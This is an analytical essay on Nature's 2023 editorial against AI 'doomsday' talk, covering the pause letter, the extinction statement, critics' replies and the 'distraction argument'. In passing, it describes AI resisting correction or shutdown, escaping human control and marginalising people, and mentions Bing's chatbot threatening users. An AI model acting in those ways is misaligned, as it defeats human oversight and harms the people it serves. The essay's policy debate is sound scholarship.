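# Nature's June 2023 editorial against AI doomsday talk: its argument, its critics and Nature's later coverage

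## What the editorial said and what it was answering

In the last week of June 2023, *Nature* published an unsigned editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (volume 618, pages 885–886). The editors argued that warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) destroying humanity drew attention away from the harm AI systems were already causing, and that these warnings benefited technology companies. Two scholars from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival wrote a reply within a month. In 2025, philosophers still treated the editorial as a leading example of the view that talk of extinction is a distraction.

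An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss from which humanity's prospects could never recover. The philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if people survive in it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the term mostly means extinction in arguments about AI. They describe two ways AI might cause it. In one, the cause is an accident or misuse, as when an AI model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. In the other, a system, usually one with abilities beyond those of people, pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists attempts to correct it. Swoboda and colleagues also found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. "Extreme risk" is better used for a wider class that also includes very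 large disasters short of extinction, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with the help of AI.

Present harms are those caused by AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs. The research and advocacy community known as AI ethics works mainly on these harms and on who holds power over the technology. The AI safety community works mainly on preventing catastrophic misuse of advanced AI or loss of control over it. These names are conventional but a little misleading, since people who worry about extinction generally do so on ethical grounds. Some researchers work on both sets of problems.

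An unsigned editorial states the view of the journal itself, unlike the news reports, commissioned comment and research papers published beside it. Grant's *Editorials*, an article on the practice in the magazine *The Scientist*, quotes Philip Campbell, then *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, who said that the journal had never signed its editorials in 140 years and that they represent "the voice of the publication". The American journal *Science* signs its editorials, which, according to its masthead, express individual views and not an official position of the publisher. Caleb Alexander, a physician who had argued for signatures, warned Grant that readers tend to give an unsigned editorial more authority than it deserves. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, one of the main critics of the 2023 editorial, had seen similar opinions from individual academics. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) explains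 that he chose *Nature* as his target partly because it has a bigger platform in science policy than any single scientist.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, then published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March but reached the newspapers a week later. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Quebec institute Mila, signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

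The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They raised concerns from both sides of the later dispute. In one paragraph, they asked whether to let machines fill the news with propaganda, whether to automate every job, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. They wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a view *Nature*'s editors could have shared. They wanted new regulators for AI, auditing and certification, watermarks to identify synthetic material, and legal liability for harm. Their notes cite both Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models, a central text of AI ethics.

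Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by his own account had spent 20 years trying to make the AI industry take the danger seriously, thought six months was far too short. In *Time* magazine on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia* reproduces the passage, and *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI safety write, gives longer extracts. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted the big computing clusters shut down and a cap, lowered year by year, on the computing power anyone may use for training. He argued that states should be willing to bomb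 a data centre that broke the rules, and should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The extracts don't discuss bias, surveillance or misinformation, which makes them a pure case of doomsday talk.

The subject gained a much more senior scientific voice when Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, said on 1 May that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Reporters presented his departure as a story about threats to humanity, but his stated fears were mixed. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he warned of fake images and text so convincing that people would no longer know what was true, of bad actors who would be hard to stop, and of lost jobs. He also said he had once thought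 machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

A week later, on 8 May, sixteen female and nonbinary experts, many of them from the Global South, publicly objected to media coverage of AI. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) announced their letter, in which they complained that technology chief executives "and their public relations departments" had long defined the coverage. They asked journalists and policymakers to turn to the communities that AI harms most. They had therefore raised two of *Nature*'s points, about who dominates the discussion and who ought to join it, seven weeks before the editorial and before the best-known of the extinction warnings.

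That warning came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed.

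Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he kept the statement short to unite people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. As a result, the sentence left out present harms, which appeared only in the accompanying material. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation called it crucial to address the negative effects that people around the world already feel, and Hendrycks listed misinformation among the immediate risks. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledges a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks and presents the statement as a way of opening discussion of the most severe. Headline writers used the extinction sentence. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from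 technology* (2023), published the same day as the statement, raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy.

Eight days later the British government announced that it would host a summit on AI safety in the autumn. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts' comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and said the summit would bring together "key countries, leading tech companies and researchers". The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. Apart from Sunak, the release quotes five people, all of whom worked for companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British firm Faculty.

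### The editors' claims

All the quotations from the editorial below are second-hand, and nearly all the sources were involved in the debate, some as critics of the editorial. The longest passage, two full paragraphs, is on the website of the AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that researches the social consequences of AI and whose director the editors had interviewed. Price first quoted the headline and closing lines in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), a reply he wrote with the historian Matthew Connelly. In it they state that Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and that Price had been its academic director. *Nature on AGI risk*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, disapprovingly quotes one more sentence. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the editorial, and one of them, Risto Uuk, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised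 the pause letter.

The editorial's central claim was that talk of doomsday gets in the way of dealing with present harms and regulating the companies responsible for them. This causal claim is hard to establish, because someone would have to show that legislators or regulators did less about biased algorithms or intrusive surveillance than they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. The quoted passages contain no such comparison. Instead, the editors reported that many of the AI researchers and ethicists *Nature* had spoken to were frustrated by how much doomsday talk dominated the debate. The 8 May letter makes that easy to believe, but frustration among researchers is weak evidence about what regulators do. Philosophers have since formalized the central claim and named it the distraction argument.

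The phrase "a magician's sleight of hand" has caused more offence than anything else in this part of the editorial. Price quotes the editors as comparing the concern about extinction to this, and he accuses them of impugning the motives of the scientists involved. His reading is natural, because a magician misdirects an audience on purpose, but the comparison could also describe an effect that nobody intended. In Price's quotation, the words that express a purpose, "to draw" attention away, are in square brackets, which means that he supplied them. The passage on the AI Now Institute's website supports the milder reading, because the editors say there that the situation "works to the advantage of tech firms" but not that anyone arranged it.

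According to the editors, that advantage arises because the "spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine" drives nations to compete in developing AI so that they can benefit from it and control it. The competition encourages investment in technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them, presumably because a government that fears falling behind is reluctant to slow its own companies down. Price's version of the sentence replaces the nations with an ellipsis, which joins the spectre directly to the firms' advantage. This makes the argument look like a simple charge that frightening talk sells products, but the editors were making a causal claim in several stages, each of which can be doubted separately. For it to be true, extinction warnings would have to make governments compete harder than they already would after ChatGPT had shown them a valuable technology, and the added competition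 would have to loosen regulation.

Documents from that spring give this chain mixed support. The people who issued the warnings opposed a race. The pause letter's signatories deplored an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, and Yudkowsky wrote that anyone talking of arms races was a fool. Altman had told a Senate committee that the risks called for government intervention, and Roose reported that Altman favoured licences for the makers of the largest models. Warnings can still have effects that the people who issue them dislike, and the British announcement is the sort of evidence the editors might have cited. In a single release, officials repeated the extinction warning, boasted that the country ranked third in AI behind the United States and China, and listed £100 million for an expert taskforce and £900 million for computing capacity. But nothing in the release indicates that the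 warning caused the spending, and the government presented both sums as existing commitments.

The editors also wrote that a real arms race in AI-powered military technology was under way and was raising the risk of catastrophic conflict, which they called "doomsday, perhaps", though not the kind that most people were discussing. That the arms race existed is an empirical claim, while its effect on the risk of conflict is a judgement. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the passage as if the competition set off by doomsday talk produced the military danger. The editorial mentions the arms race alongside the competition between nations but does not say that one caused the other. In either version, the editors accepted that AI could contribute to disaster on a very large scale. They objected to one account of how it would happen, in which the machine itself is the threat.

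Their second complaint was that doomsday talk allows "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" to dominate the conversation about AI risk and regulation, while other communities are left out. They quoted Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's director, who said that letters by technology leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". According to the AI Now Institute's *Amba Kak*, she had been a senior adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition regulator, until 2022, and had earlier advised India's telecommunications regulator. Her remark is about authority more than attention. A public letter about extinction implies that the people qualified to judge AI are those who build the most advanced systems. That framing gives no obvious standing to a sociologist who studies welfare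 algorithms, or to a person wrongly refused a benefit by one.

This complaint mixes an empirical claim (executives dominate), a causal one (the letters helped them to) and a political one (they should not). The empirical claim looks sound for the British announcement, with its five company voices. It fits the two open letters less well, since non-profit organisations published both. The pause letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories, as Roose noted, and the Center for AI Safety counted philosophers, ethicists, legal scholars and climate scientists among those who signed its statement. Yet Roose's headline credited that statement's warning to "industry leaders", as did his first paragraph, so a reader could easily have taken it for an industry document. The causal claim is weaker. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met both President Biden and Sunak in May, before the extinction statement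 appeared. It is at least as plausible that their existing access to heads of government gave the statement its weight as that the access resulted from the statement.

Having complained about exclusion, the editors wrote that further consultations on AI, including the coming British summit, "must invite a diverse list of attendees", among them researchers who study the harms of AI and representatives of communities that AI has harmed or is especially likely to harm. This is a political claim about fair procedure, and a fairly precise response to the government's guest list of countries, companies and researchers. A person could accept it in full and still believe that AI may well cause human extinction, since affected communities would have as much reason as anyone to want a say in that too.

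The editors ended by writing that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in contrast to "serious discussion about actual risks" and action to contain them. This is a value judgment, since "fearmongering" condemns the speaker as well as the speech, and no measurement would settle whether the word is fair. The sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that some narratives about existential risk are fearmongering and that those are not constructive, which hardly anyone would dispute, or that all such narratives are fearmongering. Price and Connelly understandably took the broader sense, since the headline is an instruction to stop talking about doomsday, with no exception for those who do it soberly.

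### Whether extinction is likely and whether talk of it does damage

A person who says the world should stop discussing extinction by AI might believe that extinction is very improbable, or that discussing it does damage. Neither belief implies the other, because warnings about a real danger can still enrich the wrong people or start a race, and warnings about an imaginary one can have no effect. Judging the probability requires knowing something about how AI systems work, how capable they may become and whether people could keep control of them, while judging the damage requires knowing how governments, investors and newspapers respond to warnings.

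Nearly everything quoted from the editorial concerns the harmful effects of talking about AI doomsday: rivalry between nations, investment, weakened regulation and the exclusion of other voices. The quoted passages contain no estimate of how likely extinction is and no reply to the reasoning of people who fear it, such as the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off. The writer at Marginal Revolution, who did not side with those people and had access to the full text, remarked that the editors had dismissed the risk summarily, "without engagement".

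The editorial does imply a view about probability through its choice of words. Contrasting existential risks with "actual risks" implies that existential risks are not actual. The headline instead contrasts "tomorrow's" doomsday with risks "today", but this is a difference in timing, and a distant danger can still be likely. The editorial gives no argument for treating a later risk as an unreal one, though readers who already thought extinction far-fetched would probably not have noticed the step.

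The editors still needed some such view, because the harm done by discussing extinction is a reason to stop only if it outweighs the good. The good depends on how likely extinction is and on whether discussion makes it less likely. Suppose the chance were one in ten and public warnings could reduce it appreciably. Some extra investment in technology firms and an unbalanced guest list at the British summit would then be small harms by comparison, and it would make sense to correct the guest list and keep up the warnings. The headline's recommendation is reasonable only if the chance is very small or warnings cannot reduce it. Price criticizes the editorial on this point, arguing that the editors would have needed far more certainty than they could have had to set aside a risk this large.

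The editors could have avoided that difficulty by criticizing only how people talked about extinction, without judging how likely it was. They could have argued that the warnings gave executives too much prominence and portrayed AI as too godlike, and that officials planning a summit had overlooked the people AI was already hurting. Almost all of the two paragraphs on the AI Now Institute's website can be read this way, but not the headline and the last lines, which are the parts critics quoted.

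## How safety researchers and commentators received it

People who feared extinction by AI reacted first to the headline. On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, the member who shared the editorial called its headline counterproductive and needlessly divisive. Another thought few headlines could have lost *Nature* more respect. The discussion was short, and most participants already took the danger seriously, so it does not show what safety researchers in general thought. Few people seem to have answered the editorial under their own names. *Nature* does not appear to have printed any letter about it, and Price and Connelly, who argued that the editors had overlooked the consequences of being wrong, published their rebuttal elsewhere.

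One reader on the forum called the editorial a pure appeal to authority, without any arguments, that served only to signal that respectable scientists should keep away from the subject. The editors did offer arguments, whatever their merits, about rivalry between nations and about who gets a hearing, but the criticism fairly describes how they treated the danger itself. A reader from the opposite camp conceded this and considered it the sceptics' biggest fault. Scientific authority counts as evidence, this reader wrote, but it is too easy to pick the authorities who agree with you, so sceptics had given worried people little reason to change their minds.

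The member who shared the editorial worried more about politics. If one side in the United States Congress came to believe that only its opponents cared about AI risk, and for disreputable reasons, the member thought Congress would be much less likely to regulate AI. This worry was about a whole style of coverage, and none of the passages quoted from the editorial are partisan in the American sense. But the editors wrote that doomsday talk benefits technology firms, which gives readers who accept the claim a reason to distrust the warnings without examining them.

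One reader defended a point the editors may have intended but did not state. The reader argued that public pressure can improve how people use today's AI systems, but hardly anyone outside the field can help with the technical problem of controlling a superhuman one, so most people gain nothing from hearing about that problem. The member who had shared the editorial replied that the editors were also telling researchers and policymakers what to work on. This seems right, since the editors made recommendations to governments and to the organisers of the British summit. The defence also overlooks political remedies such as the proposed pause, which would need public support.

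The same member looked for the editorial's strongest points and copied out several passages. One was about rivalry and the arms race. In another, the editors called on governments to create legal and regulatory frameworks for AI and to apply existing laws. The rest were about researchers. In April 2023 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had announced a code of ethics for submitted papers. Under the code, research involving human participants should have approval from an ethical or institutional review board, which vets research proposals. The editors wanted all researchers and institutions to follow this approach, and they wanted the boards to have the expertise to examine potentially risky AI research.

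The LessWrong member liked this idea but thought boards would have to change considerably before they would restrict dangerous research, and wondered whether people worried about extinction should write guidance to help boards recognise it. One difficulty is that the conference's own rule applies to research with human participants. A laboratory that trains a more powerful model on text usually has none, so a board that followed the rule literally would not review the project, however dangerous the result.

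### Tyler Cowen's advice to publish

Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, responded the day after the editorial appeared and was rude to both sides. He had opposed the campaign for a pause in AI development, but he faulted the editors for not engaging with the danger and called their rhetoric second-rate and conformist. He dismissed their call for a diverse guest list at the British summit as "standard lameness" without explaining why.

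He then told those who feared extinction that they had misjudged their allies. He said mainstream scientists kept them "on board" for clicks and out of a general taste for negativity, and would desert them when it mattered. His only evidence was the editorial. He added that the safety side had "utterly and completely lost the mainstream debate" among scientists, policymakers and diplomats. He recommended publishing peer-reviewed papers, with models, instead of relying on blog posts, tweets and six-hour podcasts.

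Economists use "model" to mean a set of explicit assumptions, usually mathematical, from which a conclusion follows. A critic can see which assumption the conclusion depends on and try changing it. An essay that reaches extinction in many steps is harder to check, because a reader may find each step plausible without noticing how uncertain they are in combination. If a conclusion needs ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely, it is only about 35 per cent likely. Cowen probably meant something like this when he complained of "vertically stacked arguments". People who expect disaster can answer that it could happen in more than one way, which raises the total probability, but to build a model they would have to list those ways and put a number on each.

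Cowen expected publishing to improve the arguments. He also thought that a critical mass of scientists and intellectuals would never accept them otherwise.

### Whether safety advocates had lost

The LessWrong member who shared the editorial could not see what Cowen meant, because the safety side did not seem to be losing. That was the more accurate view of governments in June 2023. Sunak had responded to the extinction statement by saying publicly that his government was looking at it very carefully, and had then announced a summit. The Biden administration's new AI research plan called for more work on existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. A few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea that AI might cause extinction. The international AI conferences of 2023 and 2024 then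 focused on safety, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, even though Cowen had declared that cause lost.

Cowen returned to the subject in a Bloomberg column, which also ran in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died, and that the movement had probably peaked with the pause letter in March 2023. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier post, in which he described the movement as completely defeated only three months after that peak. He summarised the column more mildly in *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), on his blog Marginal Revolution, writing that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement and that safety work would continue in government and in private.

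Cowen's best evidence was guidance from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and his working group. It proposed a lot of federal support for AI research and treated the American lead over China as a matter of national security. But Cowen also complained that hundreds of state bills, including one in California that would require prior approval for advanced systems, were the biggest obstacle to AI development. Many of these bills probably had nothing to do with extinction, but the California bill, at least, suggests that legislators were still acting on the kind of worry he had declared dead.

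The column's other evidence was weaker. Cowen noted that stock markets were reaching new highs, which he would not expect if the world were about to end, but an investor who foresees extinction could never enjoy the profits of betting on it. He also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had published a model in which AI adds only modestly to world output. But AI could add little to output and still be seriously dangerous, and Acemoglu himself had signed the pause letter.

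Other observers reached similar conclusions that month, though they differed on what defeat meant. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever's departure had removed OpenAI's last influential leader known to question Altman's push to deploy AI fast, and that every competitor had by then embraced Altman's belief that people should get the technology quickly. Companies can win that fight over speed without persuading scientists that the risk is small. Semafor covered the summit in Seoul, where many countries and officials were missing, and cited a journalist who took their absence as a sign that the movement towards a global agreement was faltering. In thezvi's *AI #65*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed that the fight was lost, remarking that the timing of such a claim had rarely been worse.

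Cowen's view of governments was wrong when he wrote in 2023 but closer to the truth by 2025. A Brookings writer described policymakers moving away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit. The writer approved for the time being, because resources were limited and other AI risks were more urgent, but still thought it crucial that policymakers understand the existential threat. Those priorities are close to those of *Nature*'s editors, without their contempt for the subject. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced a podcast episode with the claim that people had collectively stopped talking about the end of the world. This was one programme's impression, and it may not hold for later months, since the debate had changed direction quickly and could do so again.

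### Peer review and its obstacles

On scientific publishing, Cowen had a stronger case from the start. In April 2023 an AI researcher told readers of his blog that he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case for risk from AI. A year later, in the column that The Irish Times carried, Cowen wrote that top scientists were not publishing models in *Science* or *Nature* suggesting that AI would end the world. At about the same time, Semafor reported, *Science* published a letter in which AI researchers called for a move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". The letter was not the kind of model Cowen asked for, but it shows that the researchers could publish a call for action in one of the two journals he named.

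Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who had worked mostly on growth theory, did what Cowen recommended. With Klaus Prettner he wrote "The Economics of p(doom)", a paper on existential risk and economic growth under very powerful AI. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Growiec (2025), in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, recalled that audiences at conferences and seminars received the paper well. Journal editors still rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. Editors at *Futures*, a journal that studies possible futures, replied that the results were of potential interest but that the topic was outside the journal's scope. One journal eventually sent the paper out for review.

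This is one paper, and the account comes from its author. Editors reject many papers without review, and they may have had ordinary reasons for rejecting this one. Even so, the account weakens Cowen's inference from the lack of journal papers. Such papers may be absent because scientists find the case for extinction risk unconvincing, or because editors reject them before any scientist has judged them, and a count of published papers can't distinguish the two explanations. An author who had read *Nature*'s editorial might reasonably have expected its editors to reject such a paper without review.

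A dispute in 2025 bears on whether peer review would improve the arguments. A group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, online without submitting it to a journal. A critic writing as titotal then found faults in the model behind it, and Cowen took the critique as proof that the forecasters should have gone through peer review. This baffled some readers, since titotal had found the faults without a journal's help. But peer reviewers would have raised them before publication, and an independent editor would have decided whether the forecasters had dealt with them. The critique came after the scenario had spread, and probably reached fewer people. However, peer review can take a long time, which is a drawback when AI is changing so fast, and machine-learning researchers often circulate their papers before review anyway.

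Politicians did not need a peer-reviewed paper to persuade them in spring 2023. Sunak responded to a 22-word statement within days. But Cowen was writing about scientists and intellectuals, and the politicians' interest had faded by the Paris summit. It might have lasted longer if they had relied on an argument they had examined instead of a list of famous signatories, though competition with China could also explain why it faded.

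### Support for the editors

Approval of the editorial is harder to find than criticism. The AI Now Institute reposted, without comment, the passage that quotes its director. Organisations often repost articles that quote their staff, so this is a mild endorsement.

An opinion article in *Scientific American* made much the same case in harsher terms, though nothing shows that *Nature* prompted it. The writers accused corporate AI laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and they treated the phrase "existential risk" as fearmongering. They urged the public and regulators to look to scholars and activists who practise peer review. Cowen had already recommended peer review to people worried about extinction. If journals accept papers such as Growiec's, critics will no longer be able to dismiss that worry just by appealing to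 peer review.

### Brauner and Chan's case for working on both

Brauner and Chan (2023), doctoral researchers in AI at Oxford and Mila respectively, were more conciliatory in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* magazine that August. They had helped to draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They did not mention *Nature*, but they answered the objection they had heard most often, that the statement distracted people from present harms. They also rejected the suspicion that it was an industry ploy, pointing out that most of the signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry.

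They argued that present harms and the danger of extinction have some of the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Their example was an American system meant to allocate health care by need. Its designers used past spending as a measure of need, but institutional racism had led to lower spending on Black patients, so the system discriminated against them. Another cause is competition without much accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority adopted AI risk profiles for the sake of efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

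Brauner and Chan then argued that the same two causes could lead to future disasters. Competition would push organisations to replace people with AI systems, give those systems more freedom to act and spend less time testing them. AI might come to control much of a society's production, management and military power. If its makers still could not ensure that it did what they intended, it might pursue goals at odds with humanity's, and people could be marginalised or wiped out. They noted that Hinton now expected AI to broadly surpass people within five to 20 years. They considered even 20 years short, given how long it takes to build international institutions, and compared the problem to climate change, in which governments have to deal with present and future disasters at once.

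The argument about competition is the more convincing of the two. A company that skips safety tests to beat a rival may release a biased system today and a dangerous one later, and the same law could restrain it in both cases. The argument about design compares problems that are less alike. Someone who finds that a health system uses the wrong measure of need can replace the measure, but people who fear extinction worry about a system that would resist such a change. Fixing the first kind of fault might teach engineers little about the second.

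The remedies for present harms and extinction risk also overlap only in part. Independent audits would serve both purposes well, since auditors had already found bias in facial recognition and could also look for signs that a system was able to copy itself or escape human control. Brauner and Chan also wanted people to oversee critical decisions, governments to avoid uses such as lethal autonomous weapons, and more money to go into safety and the study of social effects. Their proposal that governments monitor large amounts of computing power is better suited to extinction risk, since an agency can wrongly accuse families of fraud using quite a small system. Brauner and Chan acknowledged that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and in those cases a regulator with a limited budget still has to decide which to fund first.

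## The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction argument is that people who talk about extinction cause present harms to get less attention than they would otherwise, which is a stronger claim than that regulators have limited budgets. Critics made this argument mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, and seldom spelled out its steps. Swoboda and colleagues supplied the steps, using *Nature*'s editorial as one of their main sources. They did not claim that any one critic held every premise, so a fault in their version is not necessarily a fault in the editorial.

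Their first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day. Their second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes now. They conclude that it does distract.

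The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. This is rather easy because the first premise is worded to combine all four effects, and it is false if any one of them doesn't occur. A critic of doomsday talk would need only one effect that was real and harmful. The conclusion is also vague about how much distraction there is. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some but doubt that it is significant, and it would have to be significant to justify a recommendation to stop discussing extinction.

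### Hype, executives, framing and laws

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes anything away from present harms.

Investment in AI did rise sharply while people were debating extinction. Swoboda and colleagues cite the 2024 AI Index Report, which put funding for generative AI at $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they found no evidence that the warnings had attracted the money. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because its success attracted investors and the rapid development that followed alarmed people. Investment and alarm would then have risen together even if neither had affected the other. ChatGPT's success probably does explain most of the increase, but nobody seems to have measured how much, if anything, the warnings added, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule out an effect.

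They also argued that extra investment need not harm anyone, because it could support work on present problems as well as future ones. This does not address the editors' worry about competition between nations that both brought in money and weakened regulation. Companies could spend the extra money on lobbying as well as on fairness research.

Swoboda and colleagues agreed that executives are prominent in debates about AI policy. But tobacco and energy executives had also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the dangers, so wealth and established influence explain the prominence of AI executives better than talk of extinction does. A company that lobbies for self-regulation can distract legislators from present harms, but companies do this in many markets, and talk of extinction gives governments one more reason to regulate. However, companies normally minimise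 the risks of what they sell, and the comparison with tobacco doesn't explain why AI executives publicise the worst possible outcome. Critics can reasonably ask what the executives gain from it.

There is little evidence on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues mention Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the Gemini image generator "unacceptable". Google took the feature offline. They also mention OpenAI whistleblowers who complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that restrictive agreements kept employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. They infer that OpenAI would rather suppress discussion of all harms than promote discussion of distant ones. Neither example is strong evidence, because Google could hardly have ignored pictures that were already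 a public embarrassment, and a company can silence its staff about specific faults while its chief executive talks about the fate of humanity.

They find the least support for the claim about politicians. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. One of his objections was that the vetoed bill overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised systems. The veto shows that a politician can hear the warnings and still give weight to other harms. It is weaker evidence that the warnings divert no attention from those harms, because California's legislators had already spent time passing the bill before he could veto it.

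Even if all four effects were real, someone would still have to defend the second premise. Swoboda and colleagues reply that more concern about one AI problem does not always mean less about another. People who worry about extinction have to consider many ways it could happen, which may lead them to other risks. But the two concerns can conflict. Someone focused on current systems may want developers to remove bias and abuse from their training data, which someone focused on extinction may expect to achieve nothing.

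They also defended the British summit's emphasis on existential risk by comparing it to climate summits, where governments put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison is only partly fair, because surveillance software and misinformation cross borders too. They concluded, partly from figures for public interest and funding, that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

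### Thorstad's version

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a version of the claim that withstands some of these objections. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he said he wants people to spend more time and money on pressing problems in the world today. Swoboda and colleagues summarise a 2024 blog post in which he argued that technology companies use talk of existential risk to portray themselves as focused on safety, which deflects attention from the harm they are doing and reduces the pressure on them to stop. He added that political leaders use the same talk to cover their failure to deal with present problems.

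On this account, talk of extinction only has to be useful to companies and politicians who were already powerful, so pointing out that executives were influential before the extinction statement doesn't answer Thorstad. A better test would be whether companies that talk a great deal about extinction face less pressure over bias, privacy or jobs than companies that don't. Swoboda and colleagues don't make this comparison. They argue instead that using talk of extinction as a distraction would be risky for a company, because worried politicians and voters would probably demand more regulation of current systems too.

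### The finite-attention model

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, argued more fully that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Agüera y Arcas is a Google vice-president, and the other three work at Quebec universities and belong to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. They began by pointing out that governments pass only so many laws each year, academics cannot consider every risk at once, and funders have to choose what to support. They added that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion gathers around a few subjects.

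The Center for AI Safety had asked the world to make extinction risk a global priority. Richards and colleagues took this to mean one of society's highest priorities, which would require ranking other problems lower. They expected those to include work on cybersecurity, privacy, biased decisions, AI's effects on jobs and authoritarian governments' misuse of AI, along with problems outside AI such as climate change and pandemics. Their answer to people who wanted all AI risks to be priorities was that regulators and academics will in practice attend to only some of the risks, whatever they say about the rest.

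Richards and colleagues also argued that rules written with superintelligence in mind could be bad rules for present problems. A government that feared an AI system spreading beyond human control might restrict the open release of models and training data, which could hinder efforts to make AI systems transparent or to prevent monopolies. This objection is stronger than the one about attention, because a bigger budget would not remove the conflict, but it applies only to some measures. Richards and colleagues named an exception that everybody should welcome, which is to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

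Limited attention forces society to choose between concerns, but it does not determine which should take priority. Richards and colleagues put present harms first because they considered extinction by a rogue superintelligence possible but extremely unlikely. They compared it to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend relatively little because other problems are more pressing. Someone who thought extinction likely could accept everything they wrote about limited laws and limited bandwidth and still conclude that present harms should give way. Their argument, like *Nature*'s headline, therefore depends on how dangerous AI is.

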